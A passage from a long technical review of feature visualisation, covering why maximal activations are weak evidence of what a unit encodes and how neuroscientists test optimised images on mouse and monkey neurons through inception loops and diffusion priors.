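Geirhos and colleagues tested only one recipe, so their results don't show how blurring would affect the score. Testing this on their sample of comparisons between visualisations and photographs would take at most 138,000 correlations, or less than 13 hours at three a second. The photograph reference points need computing only once. If static causes the early mismatch, a modest blur should raise the score in early layers, but a very wide one should lower it again, since photographs are sharp.

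### Why a high activation is weak evidence

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) compares an optimised image with a photograph in a network that predicts brain activity. The researchers optimised the image for the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. It raised that response about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. They caution that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used a single portrait, and the best of many thousands of photographs would probably have narrowed the gap.

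The gap also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations and photographs produced closer activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Some units responded slightly more strongly to certain photographs than to the visualisations.

A regulariser rules out some images, so it can never raise the highest possible activation. Ranking methods by activation would therefore favour using no regulariser. Fel and colleagues' removal experiment on FlexiViT shows this problem for both the Fourier method and MACO.

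| Method | Activation of the class output | Distance from photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.1 | 572 |
| MACO without its transparency map, crops and noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier method with random transformations | 3.2 | 673 |
| Fourier method without them | 12.4 | 736 |

These distances are on a different scale from those in the paper's main comparison. For both methods, removing the random operations more than doubled the activation and moved the images further from photographs. But a low activation isn't a sign of a good image either, because the complete Fourier method had the lowest activation of the four versions but produced images further from photographs than those of the complete MACO.

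Some channels in ordinary networks do not respond to photographs at all. In the 2023 version of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues found that 156 channels in ResNet-50 (0.69%) and 433 in ResNet-152 (0.60%) had zero activation on every image in the ImageNet training set. They found no such channels in InceptionV1. They then visualised five silent and five active channels from one layer of ResNet-50 and saw no obvious difference between the two groups. Someone who saw the detailed patterns in the silent channels' images might conclude that the network uses those channels to classify photographs.

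Even for an active unit, the image does not show what later layers do with the activation. Geirhos and colleagues cite Lehky and Sejnowski's finding about artificial units that looked like edge detectors when judged by their inputs. The units' outgoing connections showed that they detected whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

### What a maximum leaves open

A visualisation shows a unit's response to one image. Predicting its response to any other image requires an assumption about how the unit behaves between the two images. Geirhos and colleagues worked out which assumptions would be enough.

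Their model gives the viewer the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, although real gradient ascent guarantees neither the images nor the values. The viewer can then use any rule to predict the activation for a new image. The viewer can always guess the midpoint between the two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. A visualisation is useful in this sense only if it lets the viewer guarantee a smaller maximum error.

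| What the viewer knows about the unit | Do the two extreme images guarantee a better prediction? |
|---|---|
| Only that it is part of a neural network, trained or not | No |
| Its response consists of flat pieces joined together | No |
| Its response never falls as pixels get brighter, or never rises | No |
| Its response is convex (bowl-shaped) | At best, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter |
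| Its response changes no faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels | Not in general |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel, or constant | Yes, exactly |

Without such an assumption, the viewer cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

In an invented example, two units both respond to stripes, with an activation of 0 when there are no stripes and 1 when the stripes have full contrast.

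| Contrast of the stripes | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B have the same visualisation, full-contrast stripes, which gives each an activation of 1. But at half contrast, unit A barely activates and unit B is close to its maximum. If stripes in photographs mostly have low contrast, the two units respond very differently to ordinary inputs. The proof by Geirhos and colleagues uses a similar pair of functions with sharper bends, one at its minimum and the other at its maximum for the same input.

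Limiting how fast the activation can change would solve the problem here. If the activation could rise by no more than 0.1 for each 0.1 of contrast, only a straight line could reach 1, and the visualisation would determine the whole response. Activations in adversarially trained networks tend to change more slowly with the input, so in theory their visualisations should be more informative. This fits the finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that such a network's images helped people more.

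A regulariser can also add information that the unregularised image lacks, at least for very simple units. Suppose one unit computes 0.6 times the left pixel plus 0.1 times the right pixel, and a second unit has the weights swapped. With brightness between 0 and 1, both units reach their maximum when both pixels are white. Subtracting half the sum of the squared pixel values from the objective changes the best image to (0.6, 0.1) for the first unit and (0.1, 0.6) for the second, so each picture shows its unit's weights.

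Blurring after each step acts as a similar penalty, stronger at higher frequencies. For a unit that is a weighted sum of pixels, the resulting image would be a filtered copy of the weights, and someone who knew the filter could in principle undo it. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the weights can't be recovered this way.

These theorems show that a misleading unit with the same visualisation could always exist, but not how often training produces one, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. They are therefore compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured with optimised images. That result suggests that many real units respond to extreme photographs roughly as their images imply.

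Natural exemplars have the same theoretical weakness, because two units can share their ten most activating photographs and still respond differently to all the others. They pass the layer-by-layer check only because they are photographs.

The theory also predicts that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 with human accuracy scores. They ran the ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less were easier for people (rank correlation −0.36), but only when the researchers counted the first few steps. A second measure, how far the whole path departed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with human accuracy (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends on the measure and the number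 of steps.

### Images as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and they presented it as one of several tools. The layer-by-layer results are compatible with that role. However, they count against the claim that optimisation isolates causes, because an image that reaches a class output through unusual activations may show causes that rarely operate in photographs.

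Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming an explanation, and they advise always combining it with photographs and other methods. They also ask anyone proposing a new visualisation method to run the layer-by-layer check. They advise outside auditors not to rely on the images, because someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

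Researchers use the images in this supporting role, as Schubert and colleagues did with high-low frequency detectors. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used the 2017 recipe to visualise directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" or "pool table". The researchers compared the results with the photographs that best matched each direction and found them consistent.

Even if an image passes the layer-by-layer check, the unit still needs to be tested on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. The network would process that image much like a photograph of a cow, so the image would pass the check. Testing the unit on photographs of empty fields and of cows on a beach would show that it responds to grass, not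 cows.

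## Filtered preferred images shown to living neurons

Researchers can compute gradients through an artificial network but not through a living neuron. To find out what excites a neuron, neuroscientists therefore record its responses to photographs, fit a network that predicts those responses, and use gradient ascent on that network to generate an image that should excite the neuron. They can then show the image to the same animal and measure whether the neuron responds.

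Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) named this procedure an *inception loop* in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They ran it on five mice and both blurred the image and filtered the gradient, so they tested those two methods together.

### From recordings to a model

Each awake mouse watched 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, for half a second each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. Walker and colleagues showed 100 of the photographs ten times, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies somewhat, which limits how accurately any model can predict it. Their network reached 77.8% of the achievable accuracy. It had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate output for each one, with corrections for eye position,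 pupil size and running.

They also fitted a linear version of the network, with the nonlinear operations removed from its shared layers. In that model, a neuron's response depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels.

For the ascent, Walker and colleagues started with neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted fairly well. From these they chose the 150 in each mouse, 750 in all, for which the network outperformed the linear model by the widest margin. That makes sense when looking for nonlinear behaviour, but the results may not hold for the average V1 neuron.

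### How they suppressed the static

The ascent began from random noise and repeated these operations until the image stopped changing:

1. Compute the gradient in four networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and average the results.
2. Weaken the high frequencies of the averaged gradient with a filter.
3. Add the filtered gradient to the image.
4. Blur the whole image with a Gaussian whose width shrinks from step to step, as in Øygard's method.

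Averaging the four gradients suppresses static without filtering by frequency. If the static in the four is unrelated, its strength halves, while any pattern common to all four keeps its full strength. This works because the four networks model the same neuron. Someone studying a hidden unit in a classifier usually has only one network that contains it.

The gradient filter multiplies the gradient's component at each frequency f by f^(−2α). Walker and colleagues chose α = 0.1 by looking at the images, which makes the filter very mild. Given equal gradients, a two-pixel pattern grows at 72% of the speed of a ten-pixel one, a much higher ratio than a 1/f weight or a Gaussian blur of width 1 would give. Most of the smoothing must therefore have come from the averaging and the image blur. The methods section doesn't give the widths of the blur, so we can't calculate how much fine detail it let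 through.

The blur came after the gradient step, which is the safer order.

The networks' low resolution limited the detail further. Their input was 64 by 36 pixels, so each input pixel covered a block of 40 by 40 pixels on the mouse's screen. The screen was 15 centimetres away, and each block filled about 3 degrees of the mouse's view at the nearest point. If a neuron prefers stripes much finer than that, its optimised image could not show them, whichever filter was used.

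Walker and colleagues called the optimised images *most exciting inputs*. Many had sharp corners, curved strokes, dotted textures or checkerboards. They looked quite different from the Gabor patch, a small group of parallel stripes that fades out at the edges, which textbooks describe as the preferred stimulus of a V1 neuron. Images made from the linear model went through the same filters but had less fine detail, so the extra detail came from the nonlinear network rather than the choice of filter.

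### The neurons' responses

On later days, Walker and colleagues showed the images to the same mice and located the same neurons by matching three-dimensional scans of the tissue. All the images in a comparison had the same average brightness and contrast, because a neuron might otherwise respond more to one image just because its contrast was stronger. In the main experiment, each mouse saw its 150 optimised images and the 150 images from the linear model, with every image shown 20 times.

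One mouse also saw three other controls for each neuron. The first was the Gabor patch in a large grid that had the highest response predicted by the network. The second was the photograph with the highest predicted response among 5,000 new ones, each masked to show only the area that the optimised image occupied. The third was the same photograph without its mask.

| Control image | Neurons | Stronger response to the optimised image | Significantly stronger to the optimised image | Significantly stronger to the control |
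|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from the linear model | 750, in five mice | 569 (76%) | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150, in one mouse | 131 (87%) | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150, in one mouse | 114 (76%) | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150, in one mouse | 102 (68%) | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with the linear model has the best support because the result held with more animals. In an earlier version, *Inception in visual cortex* (2018), Walker and colleagues tested only two mice and found that 235 of 300 neurons (78%) preferred the optimised image.

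The photographs did better than the table's third column suggests. With a 5% threshold and no real differences, about four neurons in 150 would respond significantly more to the control by chance. Eleven did, so the best photograph was probably the better stimulus for a few neurons. The search covered only 5,000 photographs, and a larger set would probably contain stronger stimuli. The unmasked photographs are also a weak control because the network selected them based on the part inside the mask, and another whole photograph might have excited the neuron more.

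Walker and colleagues show response sizes as scatter plots of normalised values, so the counts are the clearest measure of how much better the optimised images did. The model's predictions give some idea of the margin. On average, 1.6% of the masked photographs (80 of 5,000) had a predicted response above half that of the optimised image, and 0.04% (two) had one above three-quarters.

### Why a strong response means more here

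In an inception loop, gradient ascent maximises a model's prediction of the neuron's response, and that prediction could be wrong. Walker and colleagues fitted their networks only to photographs and acknowledged that such networks don't necessarily generalise to images with very different statistics. If static raised the prediction only because of a quirk in the fitted network, there would be no reason to expect it to excite the real neuron.

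So the activation test is demanding here, although even meaningless static passes it in a classifier. The optimised images passed it for most neurons. Neurons also consistently responded more to their own images than to those made for other neurons, which had gone through the same filters. Across the optimised images, a neuron's predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.68.

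Removing static from a classifier unit's preferred image may hide part of the unit's real response. In an inception loop, however, some of the static drives only the model and not the neuron, so a good filter keeps gradient ascent among images for which the model still predicts the neuron's response accurately. Showing the filtered images to the neuron tests whether a filter does this.

Walker and colleagues showed the mice no images made without the blur, without the gradient filter or with a different value of α. Their results show that this combination produces effective images, but not how much either filter contributed.

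### An effective image may not be a typical one

Ordinary inputs may excite a neuron in ways that its best image does not show. Walker and colleagues used each image as a template and predicted a neuron's responses to 100 test photographs from how well each photograph matched the template. The linear model's images predicted the responses better than the optimised images did, even though they excited the neurons less. Walker and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that the optimised images exploit nonlinear behaviour. But it also means that treating the optimised image as a picture of what the neuron responds to gives worse predictions about photographs than using the linear model's image.

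A neuron may also respond strongly to images other than its best one. Walker and colleagues found that ascents from different random noise ended at much the same image, and concluded that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances (changes to an image that leave the response the same). That inference seems too strong, because two very different images could excite a neuron to 100% and 95% of its maximum, and an ascent that works well would always return the first. A wide blur in the early steps also erases most of the starting noise, which makes different runs more alike whatever the neuron prefers.

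Ding and colleagues later used inception loops to look directly for invariances in the same layers of mouse V1, and found them. Their analysis of the wiring between neurons suggests that invariance builds up even within this one area, since neurons that receive a signal were more invariant than those that send it.

A preferred image also leaves out whatever suppresses the neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) studied monkey neurons that respond to some degree to most images. It optimised images on models fitted to these neurons to find the image that each neuron responds to most and the one it responds to least.

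The filters may also have removed features that a neuron responds to. A V1 neuron that needed fine texture would have the same problem as the high-low frequency detectors, and its blurred image could beat every control in the table while lacking the most important part of its preferred stimulus. The controls can show that the optimised image is better than the alternatives tested, but not that it is the best possible image.

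### Replacing the filter with a diffusion model

Walker and colleagues modelled an early visual area with a small network. Area V4 in monkeys comes later in visual processing, and models of it need to be more complex. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) report that gradient ascent on those models more often produces noisy images that fit one model's peculiarities. They replaced the filter with a diffusion model, the same kind of image generator as Stable Diffusion, trained on ImageNet photographs.

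At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the noise left in the current image, and the method uses this to estimate the clean image. The fitted neuron model then predicts a response to the estimated clean image, and the gradient of that prediction, scaled to a fixed length, pushes the image towards a stronger response. The strength of the push is adjustable, and increasing it raises the predicted response but makes the image look less natural.

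Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared this with 1,000 steps of gradient ascent that blurred the gradient. They used two models of 90 neurons, one built on a ResNet50 adversarially trained to recognise objects and the other a smaller network trained only on the recordings. They scored each image with separately trained copies of the model used to generate it and with the other model, and kept the overall strength of the images constant.

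| Model used for the ascent | Model that scored the image | Blurred gradient | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet50 | Smaller network | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Smaller network | Smaller network | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Smaller network | ResNet50 | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The diffusion images had higher average predicted responses in all four comparisons, by 18% to 39% in the three where the difference was significant. Each took 46 seconds to make, compared with 219 seconds. Speed matters in a closed-loop experiment because a neuron's tuning can drift while the images are being made.

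The table also shows how much an image can depend on the model that produced it. The ResNet50 model predicted a response of 11.43 to images made by blurred ascent on its own copies, but only 4.42 to images made by the same method with the smaller network. Both models predict the responses of the same neurons, so at least one must be wrong about many of these images.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expected the diffusion images to excite real neurons at least as well as the blurred-gradient ones, and transfer between models is reasonable evidence for that. But the lack of new recordings weakens the result, because the two models learned from the same recordings of the same neurons and could share mistakes that new recordings from a monkey would reveal.

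They also warn that a prior, a built-in preference for certain images, can hide a model's biases. If a fitted model responds to the wrong thing, plain ascent might produce an odd image that would alert the researcher. A diffusion model could turn the same mistake into a convincing picture of an eye.

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026), a study of the human visual cortex, optimised images for single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. It placed no restriction on the images, so that the search could go beyond natural pictures.

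### Comparing priors by the firing of neurons

An experimenter can also leave out the fitted model. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed alert macaque monkeys pictures from an image generator and recorded how strongly a neuron fired at each one. A genetic algorithm then chose the next set by keeping the best candidates and varying them. The evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural photographs did. The generator takes the place of the filter here, because the search can reach only images that the generator can produce.

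In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce used this approach to compare two generators by measured response. DeePSim draws textures without coherent objects, and BigGAN draws realistic objects. For each neuron or small group of neurons, they ran one search per generator in the same session and mixed the two sets of images at random, so a change in the monkey's attention or in recording quality would affect both sets equally. They recorded from V1, V4 and a later area involved in recognising objects.

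Wang and Ponce concluded that the neurons' tuning aligns with both kinds of image, in a way that changes over time and across the visual areas. If so, no single prior will suit every neuron. The same design would work for comparing filters, but they compared generators that differ in the images they can produce, a much larger difference than that between two blur widths.

Generators can also miss part of a neuron's preference. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a language model to describe what monkey neurons respond to, gave the descriptions to a text-to-image generator, and tested the pictures on a computer model of the neurons, not on the living neurons. For one V4 neuron, the description correctly identified an eye-like shape, but the generated pictures did not fully reflect the neuron's indifference to background colour.

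Walker and colleagues' set-up could, with little change, directly compare images optimised with and without the blur. The experimenters would keep the 150 optimised images and replace the 150 linear-model images with ones made by the same ascent without the blur. Showing each image 20 times, for half a second with an average pause of 0.4 seconds, would take about an hour and a half.
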